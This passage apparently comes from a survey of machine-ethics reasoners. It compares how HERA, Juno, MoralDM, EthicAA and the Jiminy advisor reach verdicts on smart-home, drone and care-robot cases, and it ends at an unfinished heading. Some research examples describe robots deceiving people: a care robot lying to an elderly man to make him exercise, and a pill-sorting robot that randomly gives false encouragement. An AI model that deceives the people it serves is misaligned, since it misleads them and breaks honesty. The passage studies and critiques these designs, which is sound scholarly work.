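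The test can forbid an act that harms nobody. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice happy. Alice's happiness helps cause Bob's goal of making Celia happy but is not one of his goals, so Bob is using Alice merely as a means. If Bob adds Alice's happiness to his goals, the test permits the same gift. The test also permits some harmful acts, such as amputating one's own leg to survive, because the person who loses the leg benefits from the goal.

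Its verdicts depend heavily on the entries for who is affected and how. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), which formalises Kant's first formulation instead, objects that Lindner and Bentzen base moral evaluation on an informal and subjective notion of "affect".

### The double-effect test

The principle of double effect comes from Catholic theology. It permits some actions with bad effects, provided that the bad is neither intended nor the means to the good, and that the good outweighs it. HERA's version has five conditions:

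1. u(a) ≥ 0. The action itself is good or neutral.
2. u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended consequence c. Nothing bad is intended.
3. u(c) > 0 for some intended consequence c. Something good is intended.
4. There are no consequences x and y such that x ⇝ y, u(x) < 0 and u(y) > 0. Nothing bad is a means to something good.
5. u(cons<sub>a</sub>) > 0. The good outweighs the bad. (Here Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel count only the consequences that the action causes.)

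Lindner and colleagues illustrate condition 4 with a care robot that lies to an elderly man, Mr Smith. It tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him, so he exercises and becomes healthier. His false belief has a utility of −1, good health +5 and poor health −5. Lying scores −1 + 5 = 4 and not lying scores −5, so the utilitarian test requires the lie. The double-effect test forbids it because the robot uses his false belief to get him to exercise.

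They also describe a sinking boat whose crew can save three passengers by throwing the largest person overboard. The double-effect test permits this, even though the principle forbids harm as a means, because the test counts only but-for causes. The largest person would have drowned anyway, so throwing him overboard does not count as a cause of his death.

It is unclear how this test applies to inaction. Lindner and colleagues mark the principle as not applicable to refraining in their table of results, because refraining causes nothing in their models, but they call refraining permissible in their discussion. Taken literally, conditions 3 and 5 forbid any option, including doing nothing, by which the agent neither intends nor achieves anything good.

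### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a case in which a small modelling choice had a large effect on the verdict. They came across it while developing an example for Juno, a reimplementation of HERA inside a BDI agent. A smart home detects a fire at night. It can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. The model has four mechanisms:

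- lights_on := turn_lights_on
- people_can_see := lights_on ∨ daylight
- people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt ∧ people_can_see
- people_are_safe := people_leave_house ∨ ¬danger_in_house

The lights being on has a utility of −1, because they use resources, and people being safe has a utility of +10. Everything else has a utility of 0. The printed model has no mechanism for danger_in_house, but the example makes sense only if the fire makes it true.

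| Option | Are the lights on? | Are people safe? | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | 0 |
| Lights only | Yes | No | −1 |
| Evacuation only | No | No | 0 |
| Lights and evacuation | Yes | Yes | −1 + 10 = 9 |

A utilitarian reasoner would turn on the lights and evacuate the house, since no other option scores above 0. Dennis and Fisher wanted the home to do this too, but the double-effect reasoner they were using forbade it. They traced the problem to condition 4, which rules out using a bad consequence as a means to a good one. If an intervention switches the lights off, people cannot see to leave, so they are not safe. The lights, a bad consequence, therefore count as a means to safety. Raising the value of safety from 10 to 10,000 would not help, because condition 4 does not weigh good consequences against bad ones.

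The printed model fails two other conditions. In it, the evacuation attempt is intended to get people out of the house, and turning on the lights is intended to have the lights on. If the combined option has both intentions, the results are as follows.

| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The action is good or neutral | Pass | Neither action has a negative utility of its own |
| 2. Nothing bad is intended | Fail | lights_on is intended and has a utility of −1 |
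| 3. Something good is intended | Fail | Leaving the house counts as 0, and safety is not listed as intended |
| 4. Nothing bad is a means to something good | Fail | lights_on is a but-for cause of people_are_safe |
| 5. The good outweighs the bad | Pass | The total is 9 |

(For condition 2, Dennis and Fisher's text requires a utility "greater than or equal to zero", but their formula requires one strictly greater than zero. By the formula, leaving the house would fail as well.)

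The other three options fail condition 5 because none has a positive total. The test, applied literally to the printed model, therefore permits no action. According to Dennis and colleagues, a Juno agent with no permissible action does nothing, which here would leave the residents in a dark, burning house.

Dennis and Fisher report that the developers of Juno could not agree on a satisfactory solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating resource use as a further consequence of the lights being on. A modeller could set the utility of lights_on to 0 and add a consequence, electricity_used := lights_on, with a utility of −1. An intervention that removed only the electricity use would leave the lights on and the people safe, so electricity use would no longer be a means to their safety.

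This fixes condition 4, and also condition 2 as the text words it. Condition 3 still fails until the modeller also lists people_are_safe as an intended consequence of the evacuation. With both changes, turning on the lights and evacuating is the only option that passes all five conditions.

The repair only moves the −1 from the lights to something the lights cause, and the situation being modelled stays the same. Dennis and Fisher argue that many people could have approved the original model without noticing the problem, so approval by stakeholders does not guarantee that a system will behave as they wish. The case also suggests that a single utility scale is a poor basis for condition 4. Most people would call a few minutes of electricity a cost rather than a wrong, but the test treats any number below zero as an evil that must never serve as a means.

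### When the reasoners choose different options

*Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) describes another smart home, in which each of the three reasoners chooses a different option. It is nearly Christmas and a mother has not wrapped her presents. In this model, video games are bad for her child but keep the child quiet. The home can do nothing, turn on the game, or turn on the game and remind the mother about the presents.

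The utilitarian reasoner chooses the game alone, because the mother will then watch her favourite television show, which has a higher utility than wrapping presents. The Kantian reasoner chooses the game with the reminder. The child's quietness is a means with or without the reminder, but the child benefits only if the goal is to wrap the presents. The double-effect reasoner chooses to do nothing, because both other options use a bad effect on the child to produce a good one.

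The Kantian reasoner can only veto actions, not choose among those it permits. In Lindner and Bentzen's formalisation, Bob may stand by while Alice drowns, because he is not using her for anything. They therefore add a "meritorious principle", which selects from the permitted actions one whose goals benefit the most people. Under this principle, Bob must rescue Alice. But they found no satisfactory way to represent Kant's duty to develop one's talents, because working hard and enjoying a lazy life both have goals that benefit the person concerned.

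Dennis and colleagues met the same problem in Juno. On an evening when the children were quiet, the Kantian reasoner was as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights. For testing, they had the Kantian reasoner veto options first and then let the utilitarian reasoner choose from the rest. This is a combination rule, though they adopted it for convenience and did not argue that duties should come before utilities. Juno can also change its utilities, goals and other settings depending on the context, such as whether it is day or night.

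### Uncertainty about what people value

In the examples so far, the robot knows the utilities. Lindner and colleagues also let it hold several models with different utilities and assign a probability to each. These probabilities represent uncertainty about what people value, not about which ethical theory is right.

They illustrate this with a deliberately absurd case, in which a robot does not know whether it should bake a cake or kill three people. Cakes may be good (+1) or bad (−1), and the three deaths may be good (+3) or bad (−3), which gives four models, each with an initial probability of 0.25. The robot sees people praise a cake and later condemn a killing. It treats praise as four times as likely for good things as for bad ones, and condemnation as four times as likely for bad things as for good ones. After each observation, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Its confidence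 that an action is permissible is the total probability of the models in which the test permits that action.

| Test | Action | At the start | After praise for the cake | After condemnation of the killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Bake | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Utilitarian | Kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Double effect | Bake | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Double effect | Kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

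The praise for the cake makes no difference to the utilitarian reasoner, because its ranking of the two actions depends only on whether deaths are good or bad. If deaths are good, killing scores higher than baking, 3 to 1, even when cakes are good. If deaths are bad, baking scores higher even when cakes are bad. The double-effect reasoner does not compare the two actions, so learning that cakes are good is enough to raise its confidence in baking. The same observation can therefore affect reasoners differently even when they share a model.

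### Verdicts without numbers

*Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) also runs several theories on one description of a situation, but it ranks facts instead of adding up utilities. The description consists of facts, decisions (including doing nothing), and the events that decisions lead to. Each event can change some of the facts. For every decision, each theory returns "acceptable", "unacceptable" or "undetermined".

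Bonnemains and colleagues' utilitarian framework prefers a decision only if its good results are better than the alternative's and its bad results are less bad. If either comparison fails, both decisions are undetermined. The deontological framework uses the designer's label for each decision (good, neutral or bad) and rejects only the bad ones. The double-effect framework requires that the decision is not bad, that no bad fact is a means to a good one, and that the bad facts are proportionate to the good ones. It does not represent intentions, because Bonnemains and colleagues assume that an agent never wants bad things to happen.

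They tested the frameworks on thought experiments, including one about a military drone on its way to destroy an automated launcher that threatens an important ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile, which would save the civilians but destroy the drone and leave the factory exposed. Or it can destroy the launcher and let the missile hit the shed.

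| Decision | Utilitarian | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the missile | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Destroy the launcher | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Depends on the comparison rule |

The utilitarian verdicts depend on the assumption that any benefit to humans outranks any benefit to goods. Without that assumption, both decisions are undetermined. The deontological framework also cannot choose between them, because the designers labelled both decisions good.

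The double-effect framework forbids blocking the missile because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. This resembles the smart home's trouble with its lights, since a loss of property rules out a rescue. Bonnemains and colleagues note that the principle forbids self-sacrifice, and they ask whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at risk.

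The remaining cell of the table depends on how the framework compares sets of facts. The designers assumed that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. One rule requires every harm to be proportionate to at least one benefit, and destroying the launcher satisfies it because the factory is saved. The other requires every benefit to have at least one harm that is proportionate to it, and destroying the launcher fails because the drone's survival has none. Strangely, the decision would pass this second rule if saving the factory were the only benefit, so the drone's survival counts against it.

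Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is subjective, since the designer chooses the facts, labels, rankings and comparison rule. In their view, the advantage of a formal model is that it shows where each of these judgements enters. They also assume that the agent knows every effect of every decision with certainty, which a real drone would not.

### Theories as separate programs and files

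Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia use logic programs for a similar purpose. Their early work, *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015), applied the principle of double effect to the trolley problem. Bonnemains and colleagues objected that it measured proportionality only by the number of lives saved.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, extended the approach to a variety of theories. They wrote the framework in answer set programming, in which a programmer states rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit them. Mukherjee's reading notes on the framework outline how it reaches a verdict:

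1. It simulates the events that would follow from each course of action.
2. A causal module works out which events cause which others.
3. Another module uses ethical specifications and priorities to assess how good the consequences are.
4. The framework combines this assessment with duties, obligations and rights to judge whether the action is right.

Separating good consequences from right actions lets designers pair the same account of what is good with different accounts of what is right. It also suits the researchers' main aim of moving moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. Berreby and colleagues criticise systems that give an agent ready-made moral answers without representing the reasons behind them. A label such as "pushing is bad" in Bonnemains and colleagues' deontological framework is arguably such an answer. Later work has continued to refine the causal part, including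 *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022), which also uses answer set programming.

In *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, Rautenbach and Keet (2020) focus on how to store a theory so that an agent can load it. They argue that an agent with a single fixed theory will inevitably act against the views of people who hold another. Their example is a kitchen robot whose overweight owner asks for another batch of chocolate muffins. A robot that follows ethical egoism on the owner's behalf would bake them, while a utilitarian robot would refuse because of the costs to society.

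Their format is a general model of an ethical theory, written in XML, a standard text format for structured data. It records features such as whether consequences matter, who counts as a moral patient and which principles apply. They used it to describe utilitarianism, egoism, Kantianism and divine command theory, which holds that an action is right if God wills it. Each description takes a few kilobytes, whereas they estimate that storing every relevant opinion of one stakeholder could take gigabytes.

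A file of this kind describes a theory, but the agent still needs a reasoner that can apply the theory to a situation. Rautenbach and Keet work through the trolley problem as a use case, with an agent that controls the tracks for a rail company. Utilitarianism and egoism favour switching tracks, egoism because a single death would do less damage to the company's profits. Kantianism and divine command theory favour doing nothing.

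Their Kantian argument is that killing the worker on the other track uses him merely as a means. On Lindner and Bentzen's narrow reading it does not, because his death does not help to save anyone. Two agents could therefore both load "Kantianism" and make opposite decisions, unless the file specified what counts as using someone.

*ApplE* (2025) is an ontology (a structured vocabulary that programs can use) for describing both ethical theories and situations. It has one module for applied ethics and another for the context of an event.

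### Unresolved disagreements and missing facts

Most of these systems can show that theories disagree but cannot resolve the disagreement. In the Christmas example, HERA produces three recommendations and does not choose among them. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot could then ask a human, which may work for the choice about video games but would hardly work when a missile is already in the air. Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that one framework is not enough for an ethical decision, and they leave comparing the verdicts by voting, game theory or methods for weighing several criteria to future work. Rautenbach and Keet make it easy to switch theories, but somebody still has to decide which one the agent should load.

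The shared model must also contain every fact that any of the theories needs. The model of the fire has no moral patients and no entries for who is affected, so the Kantian reasoner could not assess it. Dennis and colleagues' other smart-home model includes the residents, records that safety benefits them and makes their safety a goal. Virtue ethics would also need a record of the agent's conduct over time, which a model of a single decision does not contain. Bonnemains and colleagues left virtue ethics out partly because being generous once does not make an agent generous.

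Somebody also has to write the model, which Lindner and colleagues list as a limitation of HERA. Dennis and colleagues found that users had difficulty specifying the goals of each action, so Juno infers them. If an action causes something on a general list of the system's goals, that result counts as a goal of the action. This saves work, but it removes the difference between aiming at a good result and merely happening to produce it. In the flower example, Bob's gift would pass the Kantian test whenever Alice's happiness was on the list, whatever his reason for giving her the flowers.

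A shared model also makes agreement between the reasoners less informative, because they can all rely on the same error. If the model wrongly records a back door as unlocked, every reasoner may approve an evacuation through it. Their agreement would show that the plan is acceptable under several ethical theories, but it would not be evidence that the door is unlocked.

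## Choosing which principle or reasoner decides

When ethical theories disagree, an agent can follow just one of them. It then never has to weigh a Kantian veto against a utilitarian total, but its designers need a way to choose which theory or principle applies. Designers have based this choice on a fixed order of preference, the context, the kind of case, or the emotions of the people involved. The smart-home governor written in Jason also used ranks, but only as a fallback.

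### A fixed order of principles

*Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) describes a judgement process for BDI agents that separates what is good from what is right. For example, stealing may be bad, but some philosophers accept that a starving orphan may take an apple from a supermarket. The process is part of EthicAA, a French research project whose models Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017) set out in *Ethics and autonomous agents*.

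The agent reaches a decision in five steps.

1. It forms beliefs about the situation and updates its desires.
2. It works out which actions would satisfy a desire and which are feasible.
3. It evaluates how good the actions are. "Value supports" link actions to values, so that giving to a poor person supports generosity. Moral rules then label actions or values as, say, moral or immoral.
4. It tests each action against every ethical principle it knows. A principle considers whether the action is feasible, desired and moral, and returns "right" or "wrong".
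5. It selects an action by using its order of preference among the principles.

Cointe and colleagues illustrate the last two steps with a case adapted from the philosopher Benjamin Constant. Someone is hiding in the agent's house from a killer. The killer asks the agent where the person is and threatens to kill the agent if it doesn't cooperate. The agent's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and it wants to avoid trouble with the killer. The table lists the agent's principles from most to least preferred.

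| Action | Double effect | Avoid whatever a moral rule forbids | Do whatever a moral rule or desire supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Lie | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Refuse to answer | Right | Right | Right |

Double effect rules out lying but does not distinguish between telling the truth and refusing to answer. The agent then consults the next principle, which rules out telling the truth, so it refuses to answer. This order is lexicographic, meaning that a lower-ranked principle matters only when the higher-ranked ones do not settle the choice. Cointe and colleagues do not derive the surprising verdict that telling a killer where to find the victim passes the double-effect test.

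The preferred principle can also fail because no action satisfies it. In the demonstration program, Robin Hood can give, steal, tax, court or wait. He wants to court Marian and steal from the rich, and Paul is the only poor person he knows of. His preferred principle requires an action to be possible, desired and moral. Giving to Paul is moral, but Robin does not want to do it, and nothing he wants to do counts as moral. Only giving to Paul satisfies the next principle, so he does that.

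The next principle would have let Robin court Marian or steal from Prince John. If his designers had swapped the two principles, he would have acted on one of these desires and Paul would have received nothing.

The printed program handles only this second kind of failure. It finds the most preferred principle that at least one action satisfies and returns every action that satisfies that principle. In the case of the killer, it would return both telling the truth and refusing to answer.

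### Ethical share trading

In *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier gave this process to agents that trade shares on a simulated market. For each share, ten agents placed random orders to imitate the noise of a real market. Another eight agents followed price trends, and two ethical agents used the same trend rule to identify desirable trades. Every agent started with a random portfolio worth about €500.

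The ethical agents had three principles, in this order:

1. Make a trade that is possible, desirable, moral and not immoral.
2. Make a trade that is possible, desirable and not immoral.
3. Make a trade that is possible, moral, not immoral and not undesirable.

One trade can support some values and go against others, so "moral and not immoral" is not redundant. The agents believed that the French energy company EDF produced nuclear power. Trading its shares supported the fight against climate change but went against the promotion of renewable energy, so it was both moral and immoral. The electrical equipment maker Legrand had an environmental label, so trading its shares was moral and not immoral.

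Cointe and colleagues charted the portfolio of one ethical agent in their simulation. The agent never changed its holding of EDF, traded Legrand most, and traded other shares when that was desirable and no moral trade was available. This behaviour follows from the settings, so the experiment mainly shows that the process ran as designed. The experiment was also small because the researchers chose a number of agents that a laptop could handle. They could not yet say how much the ethical principles reduced returns or how a population of such agents would affect a market.

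The settings have some odd consequences. Because every principle excludes immoral trades, an agent that started with EDF shares could never sell them, even though an investor who objected to nuclear power might want to. The order also puts a profitable, morally neutral trade ahead of a moral trade that the agent has no financial reason to make. Robin Hood's order instead puts a moral act he does not desire ahead of a neutral one he does.

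### Letting the context change the encoding

A fixed order of principles stays the same at noon and at midnight. Dennis and colleagues let the context change the values that a reasoner uses. They define a context specification as a pair:

⟨φ, f⟩

Here φ is a guard formula, a logical statement that is true in the context, such as "it is night". The function f takes an ethical encoding and returns a version of it that suits the context.

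The smart home that decides whether to switch off a light has three such contexts: day, evening and night. Having the light off is worth +1 in all of them.

| Context | Utility of poor visibility | Would switching off cause poor visibility? | Total for switching off | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | −10 | No | +1 | Switch off |
| Evening | −10 | Yes | 1 − 10 = −9 | Leave on |
| Night | 0 | Yes | 1 + 0 = +1 | Switch off |

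The encoding is the same for day and evening, but the decisions differ because switching off the light has a different effect in daylight. At night the physical facts are the same as in the evening, but the encoding changes because sleeping people do not need to see.

Juno, the BDI version of HERA, stores a default model and describes each context only by how it differs from the default. A context can change utilities or who is affected and how, and it can add goals or background facts. In each reasoning cycle, Juno starts from the default model and applies the updates for every context whose guard is true.

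Several guards may be true at once, as when a fire breaks out at night. If two updates gave the same item different values, the result would depend on which one Juno applied last. Dennis and colleagues therefore require the specifications to be consistent. Whenever two guards φ and φ′ can be true together, their updates must satisfy two conditions:

- u(c) = u′(c) for every consequence c whose utility both updates set.
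- K(v, p) = K′(v, p) for every action or consequence v and person p for which both updates set the effect of v on p.

Suppose the night context sets the utility of being able to see to 0, and a designer writes a fire context that sets it to 20. The two contexts are inconsistent because there can be a fire at night. The designer could change the night context's guard to "it is night and there is no fire". This prevents contradictory settings but does not ensure that 20 is a sensible value.

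The designer chooses one HERA reasoner for each Juno agent, and the agent's ethical theory stays the same when the context changes. A Kantian agent still uses Kantian reasoning during a fire, apart from the utilitarian tie-break used in testing. Context can still reverse a Kantian verdict by changing the agent's goals. In Juno's version of the Christmas example, the Kantian home turns on the games console in the present-wrapping context but not in the television context.

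### Recognising the kind of case

MoralDM, a program from Northwestern University, chooses a method of reasoning according to what is at stake. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues built it to reproduce human moral judgements, including those that depart from utilitarianism (*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, 2008). Psychologists have found that people treat some values as sacred and refuse to trade them off, whatever the consequences.

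In one test case, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp. Diverting it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people but cause 100 deaths at the first camp. A utilitarian would divert the convoy, but participants in the original study tended not to.

MoralDM calculates a utility of 1,000 − 100 = 900 for diverting the convoy and −900 for doing nothing. It then checks whether the two utilities are close. By its definition, A and B are close if

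|A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|)

where k is between 0 and 1, and a higher k makes the program less sensitive to numbers. A sacred value raises k. The causal structure of the case also affects sensitivity, for example whether the harm is direct or indirect. The program then applies one of three rules:

- If no sacred value is at stake, it chooses the option with the highest utility.
- If a sacred value is at stake and the utilities are close, it chooses the option that does not violate the value.
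- If a sacred value is at stake but the utilities are far apart, it again chooses the option with the highest utility.

Dehghani and colleagues report that k rises to 1 in the convoy case, that the utilities count as close, and that the program leaves the convoy alone. Under the printed formula, however, the utilities are not close, because the difference between 900 and −900 is 1,800, which is more than 1 × 900. They would count as close if the program ignored the signs of the numbers.

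These rules make up the first-principles module. A second module works in parallel by analogy. It compares the structure of the new case with every case MoralDM has already solved, discards those that are too dissimilar or have a different relation between the utilities, and picks the option that most of the remaining cases support. If only one module finds an answer, MoralDM uses that answer. If they disagree, it uses the answer from the first-principles module.

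Dehghani and colleagues counted a decision as correct if it matched what participants in the psychological studies had chosen. In the first experiment, MoralDM was correct on all 8 scenarios. The analogy module failed on 3 of them, once because it had no earlier cases and twice because it found no suitable match. In the second experiment, MoralDM was correct on 11 of 12 scenarios, the same as the analogy module alone, while the first-principles module alone was correct on 8. The researchers had to encode 8 of these 12 scenarios by hand because the program could not translate them from simplified English.

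Every scenario in these two experiments involved a sacred value, so the experiments did not test whether MoralDM recognises cases that call for ordinary utilitarian reasoning. They also gave little evidence about the rule for disagreements between modules, because in each reported failure one module gave no answer and the other either supplied the answer or failed too.

A third experiment tested the analogy module with every possible library of 1 to 7 solved cases. With larger libraries, the module gave more correct answers and left fewer cases unanswered. The share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but this change was not statistically significant.

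Comparing a new case with every stored one also becomes impractical as the library grows. In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus (2015) used a set of easily confused moral scenarios to test an extension that models how people retrieve analogies from memory.

### Letting emotions choose the framework

In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) proposed that moral emotions such as guilt, shame and empathy should determine which ethical framework a robot follows. Their three-year project at Georgia Tech and Penn State considered Kantianism, utilitarianism and Ross's duties. In one scenario, a robot teaches an older adult to sort pills and may offer false encouragement to reduce frustration. In another, a robot may lose a game to a child on purpose.

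Their argument was that emotions guide people's ethical judgements, so a robot meant to make similar choices should take them into account. Arkin had already worked on a component that used a model of guilt to make a simulated robot less likely to repeat a harmful action. The plan adapted it to empathy:

Empathy(i, j) = a<sub>j</sub>(β<sub>j</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>)

Here β<sub>j</sub> is the power of situation j to evoke empathy, θ<sub>i</sub> is robot i's threshold, and a<sub>j</sub>, between 0 and 1, reflects how necessary an empathetic response is. With β = 8, θ = 3 and a = 0.5, the robot's empathy would be 0.5 × (8 − 3) = 2.5. The plan does not specify which framework a score of 2.5 should favour.

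The group's 2022 architecture was simpler. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues surveyed people on what a person should do in each situation, collecting 100 responses from the public and 22 valid responses from ethics experts. The public's answers became a set of cases for "folk morality", and the experts' answers became sets for utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics.

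Someone chooses one of these six sets in advance. The robot then looks up the case that matches the user's performance (acceptable or poor) and emotional state (calm or frustrated). The user's emotion therefore affects which case the robot uses within a framework, but not which framework applies. Chen and colleagues described moral emotions as a future extension.

Each case stores probabilities for deceiving the user and for telling the truth, taken from the survey answers, and the robot uses them to choose at random. If 70% of the answers favoured false encouragement, the robot would give it about 70% of the time. Two people who made the same mistake in the same mood could therefore get different feedback, even with the same framework and case. The randomness reproduces the spread of opinion, but it is hard to see how the robot could justify its choice to the person it deceived.

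Chen and colleagues were still implementing the design and planned to test it on physical robots. In *From HHI to HRI*, Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues (2023) reported another public survey, which added a game against an adult and a swimming lesson for a young child. All the data still concerned how people should treat other people, and Borenstein and colleagues said it was largely an open question whether the findings apply to robots. By then the project had measured opinions about deception, but had not shown that using emotions to choose between ethical frameworks works well.

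### When the agent misreads the context

If an agent misreads its context, its reasoner can work correctly but apply the wrong values, with no sign of an error. Like the governor written in Jason, Juno treats anything it does not believe as false. Suppose the home's clock fails at three in the morning, so the home has no belief that it is night. It falls back on the default model that Dennis and colleagues give as an example, in which being able to see is worth 10 and electricity costs 1. Turning on the lights scores 10 − 1 = 9, so the home turns them on while everyone is asleep. With the night context, turning them on would have scored 0 − 1 = −1.

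Designers can limit the damage by putting the values that protect people most in the default model and relaxing them only when there is positive evidence for doing so. Unwanted light at night is tolerable, but a home that assumed there was no fire whenever its smoke sensor failed would be dangerous.

Model checking helps with part of the problem. Dennis and colleagues used it to explore every combination and sequence of contexts, and proved that both their utilitarian and Kantian agents always try to evacuate if they believe there is a fire. The proof assumes this belief, so it gives no protection when the sensor misses the fire. A property that does not mention context would be more robust. For example, a proof that the home never locks the residents in would hold whatever the home believed about the time or the fire.

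A second method of classifying the case can also catch a mistake. In one of MoralDM's scenarios, about Israeli settlements, the program had no rule to identify land as a sacred value, so its first-principles module gave no answer. The analogy module found the expected answer through similar cases, such as one about saving a nature preserve. If the first-principles module had instead treated the land as an ordinary good and returned a utilitarian answer, that answer would have overruled the analogy. A safer design might ask a person when the modules disagree.

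Cointe and colleagues' process can show whether a disagreement is about facts or values. Robin Hood, who does not believe Peter is poor, sees Little John give Peter money and judges the gift unethical. Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When the program replaces Robin's beliefs with Little John's, Robin judges the same gift ethical, so their disagreement is about who is poor. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* uses such judgements to let agents form an image of how ethically others behave. Replacing beliefs in this way requires access to another agent's beliefs and cannot show whose beliefs are true.

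An agent could also track its uncertainty about the context. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025) outlines a framework that would use probabilistic reasoning in ambiguous situations. In the lighting example, suppose it is dark and the home estimates a 20% chance that it is still evening. Switching off the light has an expected utility of 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1, so the home should leave it on, even though night is four times as likely. It should switch the light off only if the chance of evening is below 10%. This calculation works because both encodings measure utility on the same scale. An agent unsure whether a case calls for a Kantian or a utilitarian reasoner has no common scale unless its designers supply one.

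## Settling disagreements between stakeholders by argument

An agent can also work from the rules that people want it to follow instead of from moral theories. Beishui Liao, Pere Pardo, Marija Slavkovik and Leendert van der Torre took this approach in Jiminy, the advisor with an avatar for each stakeholder. Jiminy can use a stakeholder's norm, such as "a device that collects data should protect its users' privacy", whether it comes from Kantian ethics, a cost-benefit calculation, or no theory at all. When norms conflict, Jiminy builds arguments from them and determines which arguments can be accepted together.

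*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) introduced the idea with a smart home example. The 2023 journal version of *The Jiminy Advisor* added a three-stage procedure, a formal theory and proofs.

### Why not vote, or rank the stakeholders

*The Jiminy Advisor* rejects any fixed ranking of stakeholders. A device that always put the manufacturer first would neglect everyone else's interests, while one that always put the law first might report every offence its owners committed, and few people would want to buy it. There may also be no ranking that everyone accepts. The paper compares stakeholders to countries in international law, none of which ranks above the others.

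Even one person may want different things in different roles. As pedestrians, people prefer a car that would hit a wall and kill its one passenger rather than run over several pedestrians, but they would rather not buy such a car when they are the customers.

The designers argue that a yes or no vote from each stakeholder is not enough, because stakeholders may follow different ethical theories or none. A vote also discards the reasons behind each answer, and some of those reasons are conditional. For example, a manufacturer might oppose reporting its customers to the police unless the law requires it, so its answer depends on legal norms that another stakeholder supplies.

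### Arguments, attacks and accepted sets

An argument here is a conclusion together with the facts and norms that support it. One argument attacks another if it contradicts the other's conclusion or a step on the way to it. Three arguments about the robot outside the bathroom illustrate this:

- Look: the robot should look in, because it registered a thud.
- Wait: the robot should not look in, because the snooze is on.
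- Cancelled: the snooze is off, because the woman cancelled it.

Look and Wait attack each other because their conclusions conflict. Cancelled attacks Wait by contradicting one of Wait's premises. Nothing attacks Cancelled, so the robot can accept it and reject Wait. Look then has no surviving attacker, so the robot can accept it too.

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung gave the general definitions in 1995. For a set of arguments E:

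- E is conflict-free if no argument in E attacks another argument in E.
- E defends an argument X if, for every Y that attacks X, some Z in E attacks Y.
- E is a preferred extension if it is conflict-free, defends all its members, and is not part of a larger set that does both.

From here on, "accepted set" means a preferred extension. There can be more than one. If the woman had not cancelled the snooze, only Look and Wait would remain, and {Look} and {Wait} would both be accepted sets. If three arguments form a circle in which each attacks the next, the only accepted set is empty and therefore not useful.

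### Marijuana in a smart home

In the 2019 example, which Cardoso and colleagues later adapted, a smart home detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. Its options are to do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. The stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system.

| Norm | Supplied by | Content |
|---|---|---|
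| n1 | Parents | Smoking marijuana counts as bad behaviour |
| n2 | Parents | If a child behaves badly, alert the parents |
| n3 | Parents | If a child behaves badly and the parents have been alerted, do not alert the police |
| a1 | Child | If the marijuana is medical, n7 does not apply |
| n4 | Manufacturer | Do good to customers |
| n5 | Manufacturer | Obey the law |
| n6 | Manufacturer | To do good to customers, do not report them to the police unless the law requires it |
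| n7 | Law | If a minor smokes marijuana, this counts as illegal behaviour |
| n8 | Law | If there is illegal behaviour, alert the police |

Liao and colleagues build five arguments from these norms and the home's observations. The parents' argument, based on n1, n2 and n3, is that the home should not alert the police. The manufacturer's argument reaches the same conclusion from n4 and n6. The legal argument, based on n7 and n8, is that the home should alert the police, so it attacks the other two arguments and they attack it.

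The child's argument uses a1. It attacks the application of n7 in the legal argument, not the claim that the child is smoking. It assumes that the marijuana is medical, but the home has observed that it is recreational, so the argument from this observation attacks the child's argument.

Nothing attacks the observation, so the child's argument fails. Two accepted sets remain, and both contain the observation. One also contains the legal argument, and the other also contains the parents' and the manufacturer's arguments.

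In 2019, Liao and colleagues chose between such sets by ranking values. Each norm promotes one or more values, and they assumed the order legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health. They then needed a rule for comparing groups of values, and considered two:

- Under the "democratic" principle, one group ranks at least as high as another if, for every value in the other group, it contains a value that is at least as important. The group that includes legality wins, and the home alerts the police.
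- Under the "elitist" principle, one group ranks at least as high as another if all its values are at least as important as some value in the other group. Both groups include health, the lowest value, so they tie.

The democratic principle, which does not involve voting, brings back much of the fixed ranking that the designers wanted to avoid. They ranked values instead of stakeholders, but with legality ranked highest, a set of arguments that promotes legality will beat any set that does not.

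### The three stages

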